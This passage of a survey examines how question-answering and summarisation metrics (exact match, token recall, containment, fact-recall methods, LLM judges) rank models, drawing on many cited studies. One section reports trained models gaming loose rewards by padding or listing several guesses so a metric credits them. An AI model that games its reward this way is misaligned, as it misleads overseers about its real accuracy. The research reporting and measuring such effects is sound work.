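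Exact match is also still used as a first filter. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), which presents a method for training agents, accepts every exact match on search questions and sends only the misses to a judge. Exact match is reliable when it accepts an answer, and using it this way saves most of the cost of judging.

Some other work on search agents, models that look things up before answering, still relies mainly on exact match. *ReSeek* (2025) uses it as the primary metric on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and several other sets, and *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes it as a typical training reward for such agents. A model trained on that reward learns both to find the answer and to phrase it as the benchmark does. In ReSeek's results, Search-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 34.2 percent, and Search-o1, which had no such training, averaged 18.3 percent.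 Some of that gap could come from phrasing, which exact match cannot separate from the ability to find answers.

The same doubt applies to fine-tuning. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested models on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, where the system reads a passage and must decline to answer if the passage doesn't contain the answer. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 90.9 on exact match. Two much stronger models that were prompted but not fine-tuned, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 86.7 and 85.2.

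A judge then gave the two prompted models credit for answers that had failed exact match but were close in meaning to a reference answer. Claude rose to 92.8 and Gemini to 91.7, which reversed their order and put both above the small fine-tuned model's exact-match score. But that model would also gain up to 3.1 points from the same check, so its final rank is unknown. A fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama already had 94.2 on exact match and would stay ahead. When the judge checked only whether the passage supported the answer, both prompted models scored about 98. Sekharan and colleagues did not run either check on the fine-tuned models.

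## Token recall as a measure of correct answers

Grading answers with a language model costs money, and the grades depend on the judge and its prompt. A cheaper alternative is token recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, which does not penalize extra words.

Adlakha and colleagues tested token recall in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, the study with the One Direction question. The model's reply began with "One Direction are from London, England", which on its own scored 0 on exact match and 0.5 on F1. The full reply also named Mullingar, which was true but not in the passages the model had received, and this lowered F1 to 0.36. Token recall is 1 with or without Mullingar.

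### Recall against 1,200 human judgements

The study used Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama-2, which differ mainly in their training. Flan-T5's training data included questions from two of the three benchmarks, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 had also gone through preference training. Each model got the same instruction, along with a question and several Wikipedia passages picked by a search component. The benchmarks were Natural Questions; HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two passages; and TopiOCQA, whose questions come up in a conversation.

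Four graduate students judged the replies to 100 questions from each benchmark, 1,200 replies in all. Two students judged each reply, and a third decided when they disagreed, which happened in about 8 percent of cases. The students looked only at the part of the reply that answered the question. They accepted 961 of the replies.

Exact match credited 22 percent of the replies that people accepted, and token F1 gave 39 percent of them a score of 0.5 or more. Token recall averaged 0.85 on accepted replies and 0.23 on rejected ones, close to the averages of 0.89 and 0.13 with GPT-4 as the judge.

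The next table shows how well each metric's scores agreed with the students' verdicts on individual replies. The values are Spearman rank correlations multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement.

| Metric | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 67.5 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 61.4 |
| Token recall | 60.0 |
| BEM (trained on judgements of equivalence) | 53.7 |
| Strict recall (whole reference must appear) | 52.5 |
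| Token F1 | 47.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.9 |
| Token precision | 43.9 |
| BERTScore F1 | 31.9 |
| Exact match | 27.3 |

Token recall counts the same shared words as F1 but ignores the output's length, which was enough to raise the correlation from 47 to 60. BERTScore gives credit for synonyms, but its F1 form keeps the length penalty and did worse than plain F1. Its recall form did better than its F1 form (38.8 against 31.9). In this sample, the penalty for extra words distorted the scores more than the requirement for exact wording did.

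Of 448 accepted replies with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61 percent gave more information than the reference. Asked at which theatre the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist, Alpaca gave the right theatre in a sentence that also named the composer and the city. Recall does not penalize the extra words. Another 11 percent answered open-ended questions, where recall does not help. When asked what the Watergate scandal was, Flan-T5 described it correctly in words that barely overlap with the reference. GPT-4 as a judge also failed most often on questions of this kind.

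### The ranking with and without the length penalty

Adlakha and colleagues then compared the four models with FiD, a question-answering system fine-tuned separately for each benchmark. All scores are percentages.

| System | Natural Questions: exact match | F1 | Recall | HotpotQA: exact match | Recall | TopiOCQA: exact match | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 46.6 | 53.9 | 54.5 | 48.4 | 60.6 | 36.5 | 61.6 |
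| Flan-T5 | 41.2 | 50.6 | 54.0 | 58.1 | 71.3 | 18.3 | 52.5 |
| Alpaca | 8.8 | 19.5 | 48.8 | 16.3 | 57.5 | 5.9 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 58.0 | 5.7 | 66.8 | 2.7 | 67.4 |
| Llama-2 | 0.6 | 9.8 | 59.3 | 1.4 | 69.8 | 1.0 | 61.4 |

On Natural Questions, exact match and F1 rank the five models in the same order, with FiD first and Llama-2 last. Recall ranks Llama-2 first and GPT-3.5 second, and keeps the other three in the same order. Seven of the ten pairs of models switch order, so Kendall's tau between exact match and recall is −0.4.

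Chat models lead on recall by much less than they trailed on exact match. The study reports GPT-3.5's advantage over FiD as 6.48 percent of FiD's score, or about 3.5 points. The advantage is 6.2 points on HotpotQA and 5.8 on TopiOCQA. Recall does not favour chat models everywhere, since Flan-T5 leads on HotpotQA by every measure, probably because it had trained on that benchmark's questions.

By contrast, the choice of metric made little difference in Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, which taught Llama-2 new facts in several ways and reported exact match and recall for each. In the main comparison, the two metrics ranked the training methods identically for the 7-billion-parameter model and for the 70-billion one, and recall was only 0.5 to 6.3 points higher than exact match. In further tests, a few methods that were close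 on exact match changed places on recall, and one gap between the metrics reached 11.5 points, compared with 57 points for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions. Most of the methods included training on short question-answer pairs, and even plain continued pretraining included 64 of them so that the model would not forget the format. When models share an answer style, the length penalty affects them about equally.

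### Gaps in the validation

The correlation of 60 is for individual replies. Adlakha and colleagues acknowledged that, with only four models, a correlation between system rankings would not have been statistically significant. But agreement on individual replies does not rule out a consistent bias towards one kind of system.

The students judged no answers from FiD, so the size of recall's error is unknown for a system that answers in two words. It could easily differ from the error for a chat model, because a long wrong reply has more chances to contain a word from the reference by accident. Suppose that 40 percent of the answers from both FiD and GPT-3.5 were wrong. If GPT-3.5's wrong replies averaged a recall about 0.09 higher than FiD's, that would account for its whole lead of 3.5 points. That difference is plausible, since wrong replies from the four models averaged a recall of 0.23.

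Human ratings from another study make it less likely that the lead is an accident. Wang and colleagues compared open-domain systems under a different set-up and found that people accepted ChatGPT-3.5's answers on Natural Questions 4.1 percentage points more often than a FiD system's. Recall ranks the two systems in the same order, with a roughly similar gap.

The students also saw only cases in which the search component had found the right passage, which were 37 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, 62 percent in TopiOCQA and 79 percent in HotpotQA. The scores in the table, however, cover all questions. When the right passage is missing, a model has to guess or rely on memory, which presumably leads to more wrong answers, and recall is least trustworthy on those.

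On Natural Questions, FiD read up to 100 passages per question, and the other models read 8. The extra passages should have helped FiD, so they cannot explain why GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 did better. FiD was also much smaller, with 220 million parameters to Llama-2's 7 billion. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about which training method is best, but it does show how much a ranking depends on the metric.

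The researchers repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt, an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. This changed the recall scores by far more than 3.5 points.

| Model | Recall, first prompt | Recall, with "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 59.3 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.0 | 34.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 54.0 | 50.5 |
| Alpaca | 48.8 | 48.0 |

With the new prompt, all four models scored below FiD's 54.5, and GPT-3.5 fell to last place. Part of its fall is a real failure, because GPT-3.5 refused 39 percent of the questions for which it had the right passage, up from 2 percent. But a refusal scores 0 whether or not the passages contained the answer, so refusing when the answer is missing gets the same recall as inventing one. Alpaca almost never refused, and its recall barely fell.

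### Words that the source does not support

Recall ignores everything in a reply beyond the reference's words, including made-up details. The same study therefore pairs it with a second metric. K-Precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the source passage $K$:

$$\text{K-Precision} = \frac{\text{words of the reply that appear in } K}{\text{words in the reply}}.$$

An older metric, K-F1, also measured how much of the passage the reply covered. That makes little sense for a question with a short answer, which should use only a small part of the passage.

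To check K-Precision, the researchers gave the models the right passages for 50 questions per benchmark. The same four students marked each reply as fully, partly or not at all supported. After the researchers removed cases with an unsuitable passage, 544 replies remained, and 85.3 percent of them were fully supported. K-Precision had a correlation of 49.8 with the students' verdicts, close to GPT-4's 55.0 and far above GPT-3.5's 23.9. The correlation for K-F1 was −10.3.

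K-Precision changes the order of the models again. On Natural Questions, Flan-T5 scored 94.0, Alpaca and Llama-2 both scored 69.4, and GPT-3.5 scored 65.5. Flan-T5 also led on the other two benchmarks, although GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 had ranked highest on recall. Adlakha and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are more often correct but keep less closely to their sources.

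Some of the difference may come from style, because K-Precision is also an overlap metric. It penalises each word that the passage lacks, which could be an invented fact or a paraphrase. A chat model that answers in its own full sentences will lose points that a model copying a short phrase keeps. GPT-3.5's score of 65.5 therefore does not mean that a third of its claims were made up. Human verdicts for each model would show how much of the difference comes from style, but the study reports them only for all four models combined.

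The researchers acknowledged that both metrics can easily give high scores to bad replies. Recall gives the same score to a statement and its negation, so "One Direction are not from London, England" would score 1. A reply that copies the passage scores 1 on K-Precision, and if the passage contains the answer, it also scores 1 on recall, so using both metrics does not solve the problem. To address this, the researchers also tested models with an irrelevant passage, where the right response is to decline and a model that always copies would fail. GPT-3.5 declined 98 percent of the time on Natural Questions, and Alpaca never did. But GPT-3.5 also declined 47 percent of the time when given the right passage.

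### Recall and containment in recent research

Many current studies use a stricter version of token recall, called Match, subspan exact match or cover exact match, which counts an answer as correct if it contains a whole reference answer. In the 2023 validation, it correlated less with human judgments than token recall did (52.5 against 60.0), because it gives no credit for a partial match.

Token recall is appealing because it is simple and repeatable. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) chose Match over an LLM judge to save computation and keep the results from shifting whenever the judging model changes. In *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), a study of training rewards for factual questions, the original rule also accepted an answer contained in the reference. When the researchers dropped that option and rescored 35,821 questions, their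 method's lead over a rival grew from 5.4 to 6.3 points.

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent check of token recall in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. They asked instruction-tuned models about invented events, so the models could answer only from the documents in their prompts. Over 171,228 answers, token recall closely tracked an LLM judge's assessments, while exact match and F1 declined because the answers got longer. The setting favoured recall because the typical reference answer had two words, the models had documents that stated or implied the answer, and the judge was a language model instead of a person.

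Recall works less well when references are long or varied. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) reports that common words strongly affect recall, and that Match is always zero on long reference answers. *XDomainBench* (2026) removes common words before computing recall and F1. *CitePretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept a containment score for one set of questions but replaced recall with an LLM grader for another, RepliQA, because the researchers found recall too uninformative. *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory in models that handle images and text, uses an LLM judge as its main metric. Its answers include dates, counts, rankings and refusals, and models often surround them with several sentences of reasoning. The judge was too lenient on answers of one to three words, so the researchers had to correct for this.

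Containment can also go badly wrong on a ranking. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, scored many systems both by containment and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts, two systems stand out:

| System | Containment | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| IRCoT (GPT-4o-mini, alternating between search and reasoning) | 49.2 | 11.4 |
| Marco-o1 (a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model) | 44.2 | 18.4 |

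IRCoT ranked third by containment among the 13 methods that used GPT-4o-mini, but last by the judge. Marco-o1 beat 13 of the 14 other baselines in its group by containment and lost to all 14 by the judge. A likely reason is that many of the benchmark's questions ask for a choice between two named things, and a reply that reasons about both will contain the reference answer even if it picks the wrong one. Errors by the judge may also contribute, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 as a judge often rejected correct long answers. Without human ratings, nobody can tell how much each problem contributes. R1-Searcher led on this benchmark by both measures.

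### Rewarding answers that hedge

Longer replies raise token recall even when nobody lengthens them for that purpose. The problem is worse when a system is rewarded for exploiting the metric, as happens when developers also use it for training.

Measures that check only whether the correct answers appear don't penalize wrong ones, which is easiest to see in questions with several correct answers. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) notes that subspan exact match, applied to a clean list of answers, gives credit only if the list contains every correct item. A list with every correct item and 50 wrong ones would still pass, so the study focuses on measures that include precision. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research questions online, calls adding wrong answers in this way "hedging". It scores lists by F1, which wrong items lower. For a question with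 one answer, it marks a response that names both the winner and the runner-up, "Brazil and Italy", as a failure.

Models can learn to exploit this loophole during training. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, trained models to use a search engine by rewarding correct answers. In early experiments, the models learned to write very long answers that were more likely to include the correct one. The researchers call that reward exact match, but strict exact match gives no credit to a long answer that only contains the correct one, so they probably used a looser rule. They switched to F1 to account for precision.

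Song and colleagues compared three rewards on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The figures are containment scores.

| Reward in training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Containment | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

The containment reward often produced long replies with irrelevant material around the right answer. Even on containment, its average score was slightly lower than the F1 reward's. The exact-match reward did worst by far, mainly because it failed on two of the three benchmarks.

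F1 is not clearly the better reward, however. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search, but with a different training algorithm. Training with the F1 reward was less stable than with the exact-match reward and produced answers about 18 percent longer. The model trained on exact match scored higher on both exact match and F1. The two studies used nearly the same model but got different results, so the effect of the reward probably depends on other details of the training.

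Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, give the clearest measurement of what a loose scoring rule can hide. Their system answers questions from a set of facts that may be wrong and from information stored in the language model, and a small trained selector chooses among the candidate answers. The system's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At first they counted an answer as correct if it contained the right name, and they trained the selector on labels made with the same rule.

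The selector learned to choose long candidates that listed several names. Under a strict rule, the system's score fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the competing methods' scores changed by only a few points. Of the answers marked correct under the loose rule, 435 from the system were longer than six words, compared with 32 from a plain model that answered directly. After the researchers changed the labels and the scoring, the system scored 45.3, against 29.4 for the best competitor. It did have an advantage, but the first evaluation could not have shown it.

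They fixed this by passing every method's long answers through one shared step that extracts the answer without seeing the reference, and then matching strictly. A cruder way to stop a model from listing guesses is to keep only its first one, but this mis-scored one model in the same project. The prompt asked for names separated by a vertical bar, but Llama-3.1-8B often wrote the subject first and the answer second, as in "Piqray | 300 MG" for a question about a dose. Scoring only the first part gave this model 14.0, and scoring the whole answer gave it 27.5. Pham Van and Tran recommend comparing answer lengths across methods, which needs no human ratings and would have shown how the selector raised its score.

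## Counting the facts a summary recovers

Token recall works for a two-word answer, but a fifty-word reference summary has many words that a bad summary would also use. Summarisation researchers therefore developed a kind of recall that counts facts. A person or a language model lists the facts in a reference and checks how many a summary conveys, regardless of wording.

### The Pyramid method

The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, is the best-known way to count the facts a summary recovers. Several people summarise the same article. Annotators split these reference summaries into content units, each a short statement of one piece of information, and weight each unit by the number of references that contain it. They then check which units a system's summary conveys. The score is the total weight of those units, divided by the highest total that a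 summary with the same number of units could reach.

The weights account for disagreement among writers. *The Pyramid Method*, a later article by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, starts from the fact that summaries with different content can be equally good. A fact that every writer included probably matters more than one that only a single writer included.

Suppose three people summarise an article about a bridge, and two systems, X and Y, each convey two of the facts.

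| Content unit | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 | Weight | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed on Monday | yes | yes | yes | 3 | yes | yes |
| Engineers found cracks | yes | yes | yes | 3 | no | no |
| Repairs will take six months | yes | yes | no | 2 | yes | no |
| Ferries will be free | no | yes | no | 1 | no | no |
| The bridge opened in 1962 | no | no | yes | 1 | no | yes |

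X has a total weight of 5 and Y has 4. The best possible total for two units is 6, so X scores 0.83 and Y scores 0.67. X's score would be the same if its wording were "the crossing shut on Monday". With only the third reference, Y would recover two of three facts and X only one, so Y would score higher.

### Atomic content units

The method is expensive because it needs several references and expert annotators. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler version, with one reference and no weights, to build a large set of human judgements called RoSE. Each reference is split into atomic content units (ACUs), which are facts too small to need further splitting. Each sentence has one unit for its main clause and one for every further fact, with just enough context to make sense. For example, the reference sentence "Brazilian was taken off at half-time, with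 Didier Drogba replacing him" has three units: the footballer Oscar is Brazilian, he left the match at half-time, and Drogba replaced him.

The researchers wrote all 21,800 units themselves, which took about 150 hours. Crowd workers then decided for each unit whether a system's summary conveyed it. The score for a summary $s$ is the share of the reference's units $A$ that it conveys,

$$f(s,A) = \frac{|A_s|}{|A|},$$

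where $A_s$ are the units found in $s$. To offset recall's advantage for longer summaries, a second version multiplies the score by

$$e^{\min\left(0,\;(1-|s|/|r|)/\alpha\right)},$$

where $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the summary and the reference. For CNN/DM, $\alpha$ is 2, so a 70-word summary loses about 13 percent of its score against a 55-word reference.

RoSE has 22,000 summary scores from about 50,000 individual judgements. It covers 28 systems, with 12 for CNN/DM, 8 for XSum and 8 for SamSum, a dataset of everyday chats. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 for matching facts to summaries, compared with 0.49 among the crowd workers who rated whole summaries for *SummEval*.

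ROUGE agreed well with the ACU scores when it also measured recall. On CNN/DM, Kendall's tau between the average scores of the 12 systems and their ACU scores was 0.79 for ROUGE-1 recall and 0.88 for ROUGE-L recall. For the F1 versions it was only 0.15 and −0.03, because F1 penalises length and the unadjusted ACU score doesn't. The systems GSum and GLOBAL had almost the same ROUGE-1 F1 (45.5 and 45.2), but GSum's summaries were 40 percent longer and recovered 44.5 percent of the units, against GLOBAL's 36.4 percent. With the length penalty, their ACU scores were also nearly equal.

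All 28 systems were fine-tuned on the dataset they summarised, so these correlations describe agreement within one training method. Even among these systems, ROUGE-1 recall had a tau of only 0.09 on the one-sixth of system pairs with the closest ACU scores.

### Four ways of asking people

Liu and colleagues also had workers from the same pool rate summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles on a scale of 1 to 5 in three other ways. In the first, workers saw only the summary and rated how good it seemed. In the second, they also saw the article and rated how well the summary captured its key points. In the third, they compared the information in the summary with that in the reference.

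The table shows results for four systems. BART and BRIO were fine-tuned on CNN/DM, T0's instruction data included CNN/DM, and GPT-3 is the version that Goyal and colleagues had tested.

| System | Words | Summary only | With the article | Similarity to reference | Units recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 26.8 |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 36.7 |
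| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 42.9 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 29.5 |
| Reference | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3 came first when workers had no reference and last when summaries were judged against one. The two methods without a reference ranked the systems identically, as did the two with one. Between the two rankings, four of the six pairs of systems changed order, giving a tau of −1/3. The study was too small to show that the closer pairs differ, but GPT-3's fall from first to last is hard to attribute to chance.

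The 12 fine-tuned systems showed the same split. Ratings made with the article correlated at 0.93 with ratings of the summary alone, but at −0.09 with the length-adjusted ACU score. Whether ROUGE appears to work therefore depends on the human evaluation method. For ROUGE-1 F1, tau was 0.84 against the ratings of similarity to the reference, 0.64 against the length-adjusted ACU score and −0.21 against the ratings made with the article.

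### Preferences that come before the article

The correlation of 0.93 raises an objection to open-ended preference judgements, including those that put GPT-3 first in 2022. If people give a summary nearly the same rating whether or not they have the article, they may be rating a style they like. Liu and colleagues checked for this in four workers who had each rated about 20 examples. A worker's ratings with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings without it, but at only 0.19 with other workers' ratings of the same summaries with the article. A worker's own taste therefore predicted their ratings better than the opinions of others who had read the article.

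Liu and colleagues warned that preference-trained models may overfit to such tastes and then do well in evaluations that reward them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard (2023)* supports this worry. In its experiments, annotators preferred more assertive outputs, and overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive.

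One of these tastes may be for longer summaries. Among the fine-tuned systems, average ratings from people who had the article correlated at 0.88 with average summary length. But GPT-3's summaries were as long as BART's and still got higher ratings, so length cannot explain its whole lead. The preference for length may also vary with the task. In the ranking data of *Peering Through Preferences (2023)*, preferred and rejected answers were about equally long on average, though the researchers cautioned that people may still favour longer answers in general.

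The 0.93 correlation supports the objection less than it appears to, because it compares system averages. For single summaries the correlation was 0.53, so the article did make a difference. Readers can also judge some real qualities, such as clarity, without the article, and they may rate a longer summary higher simply because it covers more. The data cannot distinguish a reader who ignores the article from one who reads it and reaches the same judgment.

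### Facts that one reference leaves out

A second problem with using RoSE to overrule readers is that the facts being counted still come from the reference, even though ACU scores don't depend on its wording. Each CNN/DM reference would score 1 on its own units, yet readers gave these references the lowest ratings in the table, and raters in the study with freelance writers also put them below most models.

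One of the articles in RoSE is about a football match in which Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with Chelsea's Oscar. The reference has nine units. BRIO's summary conveys seven of them and GPT-3's conveys three, partly because it omits Ospina's name and the time of the substitution. GPT-3's summary does mention that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty and that Oscar may have had a concussion, but these facts earn no credit because they aren't in the reference. Workers who were given the article rated GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33.

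Measuring fact recall against a single reference summary rewards a fine-tuned model for learning which facts the dataset's editors tend to pick. That skill is useful if the user wants summaries like the editors', but a reader may want different facts.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem of reference quality. They argued that researchers should state in advance what an evaluation measures, and use existing datasets only for tasks that the references define well, such as summarising within a length limit. On that view, GPT-3 can be both the readers' favourite and the worst at reproducing CNN/DM's choice of content. ROUGE's low score for GPT-3 then partly reflected a real difference in content, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of overall quality.

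### Smaller units and newer models

Not all general-purpose models have GPT-3's low recall. *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaced ACUs with question-answer pairs. For each verb in a reference, annotators wrote short questions about who did what, with the answers. If the reference says that a British firm developed a vaccine and a summary says only that the vaccine took 30 years to develop, the summary gets no credit for the ACU "British firm developed the vaccine" but gets credit for the pair about what was developed. References had 17 pairs on average, compared with 11 ACUs.

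The researchers compared five models fine-tuned on CNN/DM with five language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, prompted with one example summary. Three people judged whether each pair was present in each summary, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.74. The averages below are calculated from the published scores for 50 articles.

| Measure | Fine-tuned models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
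| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Question-answer pairs recovered | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| The same, with penalties for length and repetition | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Every fine-tuned model beat every language model on ROUGE-2 F1, but the language models won 11 of the 25 comparisons between the two groups on pairs recovered. Counting facts therefore removed the fine-tuned models' lead on the same references, and the penalties restored part of it. The small Llama 3 model, which sometimes repeated itself and averaged 273 words per summary, gained most from leaving the penalties out. It scored 0.54 without them and 0.40 with them.

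GPT-4 recovered 0.55 of the pairs and BRIO 0.56, whereas the older GPT-3 was far behind BRIO in RoSE. GPT-4 may have benefited from the example in its prompt and from writing longer summaries, which averaged 103 words to BRIO's 66. The annotators in the newer study also judged more leniently. Nobody scored the same language-model summaries with both kinds of unit, so how much each factor contributed is unknown.

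Zhang and colleagues also tested how well automatic metrics reproduced the human ranking. The table gives each metric's Kendall's tau with the human scores, using the recall versions of the overlap metrics and BERTScore.

| Metric | Five fine-tuned models | Five language models | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
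| Human-written pairs, checked by GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Machine-written pairs, checked by GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

ROUGE-2 and BERTScore worked fairly well among the fine-tuned models but badly across all ten models. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of five changes tau by 0.2, so the smaller differences mean little. The last two metrics also have an advantage because they use the same kind of unit as the human scores. Still, the results suggest that a language model can do the checking, and that more of the error comes from having a machine write the pairs than from the checking.

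### Language models that check facts

Early automatic versions used smaller models trained for each step. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation (2023)* extracts ACUs with a version of T0 fine-tuned on RoSE's units, then uses a second model to test whether a summary implies each one. However, *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation (2024)* reports that splitting the reference into sentences worked better than the best machine-made units for ranking systems or long summaries on a few datasets.

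Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, gave the checking to a general language model, GPT-4 by default. The prompt contains a list of key facts, each a short sentence with at most two or three names or other entities, and the numbered sentences of the summary. For each fact the model answers yes or no and gives the numbers of the sentences that convey it. With $K$ the key facts and $S$ the summary's sentences,

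$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts conveyed}}{|K|}, \qquad \text{conciseness} = \frac{\text{sentences that convey a key fact}}{|S|}.$$

If a three-sentence summary conveys three of four key facts and uses two of its sentences to do so, it scores 75 percent on completeness (three of four facts) and 67 percent on conciseness (two of three sentences). People can write the key facts, or the model can extract them from the reference.

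The test data, published in 2020, were 2,500 summaries by 25 systems. People identified the key facts and matched them to the summaries. The table shows agreement with the human completeness scores.

| Metric | Single summaries (Pearson) | Ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| G-Eval, a GPT-4 judge that rates the whole summary | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| FineSurE, key facts by people | 0.69 | 0.95 |
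| FineSurE, key facts by GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to G-Eval, whose coherence score had to be used in place of a completeness score. On individual facts, FineSurE agreed with people at an alpha of 0.65, about the same as the 0.66 among the human annotators. The result depends on which model does the checking. With Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), the correlation on single summaries rose to 0.76, and with the small model Phi-2 it fell to 0.09. The 25 systems predate chat models, so the test could not detect a bias for or against chat models.

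Researchers use similar methods for long answers written from search results. In 2024, NIST's annual search evaluation, TREC, tried AutoNuggetizer, in which a language model lists the facts, or nuggets, that answers to each question should contain and checks the answers against the list. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) compared its scores with a mostly manual evaluation on 21 questions. Tau was 0.78 for the ranking of systems but only 0.32 for individual answers. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) found the same pattern. Tau for system rankings was 0.89 to 0.90 when people edited the model's facts and matched them to answers by hand, and 0.73 to 0.76 when people also wrote the facts. For individual answers it was 0.30 to 0.44. The automatic scores can therefore rank systems but are a poor guide to the quality of any one answer.

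### Key facts drawn from the article

Taking the key facts from the article avoids the problem of a poor reference. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) did this in *UniSumEval* for 225 texts in nine domains, from news to science fiction. GPT-4 Turbo listed candidate facts, three other language models voted on them, and people removed those that were wrong or unimportant. Crowd workers then matched the remaining 2,509 facts to summaries by nine models. The table gives the percentage of key facts that six of the models recovered.

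| Model | Short articles | Long articles | Average, including dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART (fine-tuned) | 67.9 | 16.3 | 40.7 |
| Flan-T5 (fine-tuned) | 43.5 | 16.3 | 34.1 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | 61.6 | 29.1 | 41.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 64.2 | 32.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.7 | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.3 | 45.0 | 66.3 |

The best general-purpose models scored far higher on average. On short articles from CNN/DM and the how-to site WikiHow, BART beat Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. Most of BART's overall deficit came from long texts and dialogues. BART and Flan-T5 had fewer than 700 million parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of size.

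The key facts may also have favoured the language models. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the list of facts and came first in the test, which also included the three models that voted on the list. A model has an advantage if it picks the same facts when it drafts the list and when it summarises. Human checkers could only remove facts, and they removed 6 percent.

A successor benchmark reduces this concern but does not remove it. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* used human-written summaries to decide which categories of information, such as decisions in a meeting, matter in each domain. GPT-4o then proposed facts in those categories. Two experts preferred the resulting lists to those of *UniSumEval* 75 percent of the time, and the workers who matched the facts agreed with an alpha of 0.79. GPT-4o ranked only fourth of eight models on completeness in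 English, behind Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5. All six general-purpose models ranked above the fine-tuned BART and mT5. The researchers also found that language models are biased when they evaluate their own summaries, so the choice of model for an automatic check still matters.

The source of the facts seems to affect how training methods rank at least as much as the switch from counting words to counting facts. When the facts came from CNN/DM reference summaries, fine-tuned models scored higher than GPT-3 and about the same as newer language models. When the facts came from the article, general-purpose models usually scored highest. The studies also used different texts and models, so none of them isolates the effect of the source.

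Some training differences show up clearly in fact recall. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 language models on 1,800 conversations with 27,631 key facts. Gemini 3 Pro extracted the facts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 matched them to the summaries. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before it answers, recovered 71.7 percent of the facts, compared with 60.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. People reviewed only the facts that Gemini rejected on a second look, so about 94 percent of the final list had no human check. Using Gemini to extract the facts did not obviously favor Gemini models, since GPT-5 recovered 81.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.4 percent.

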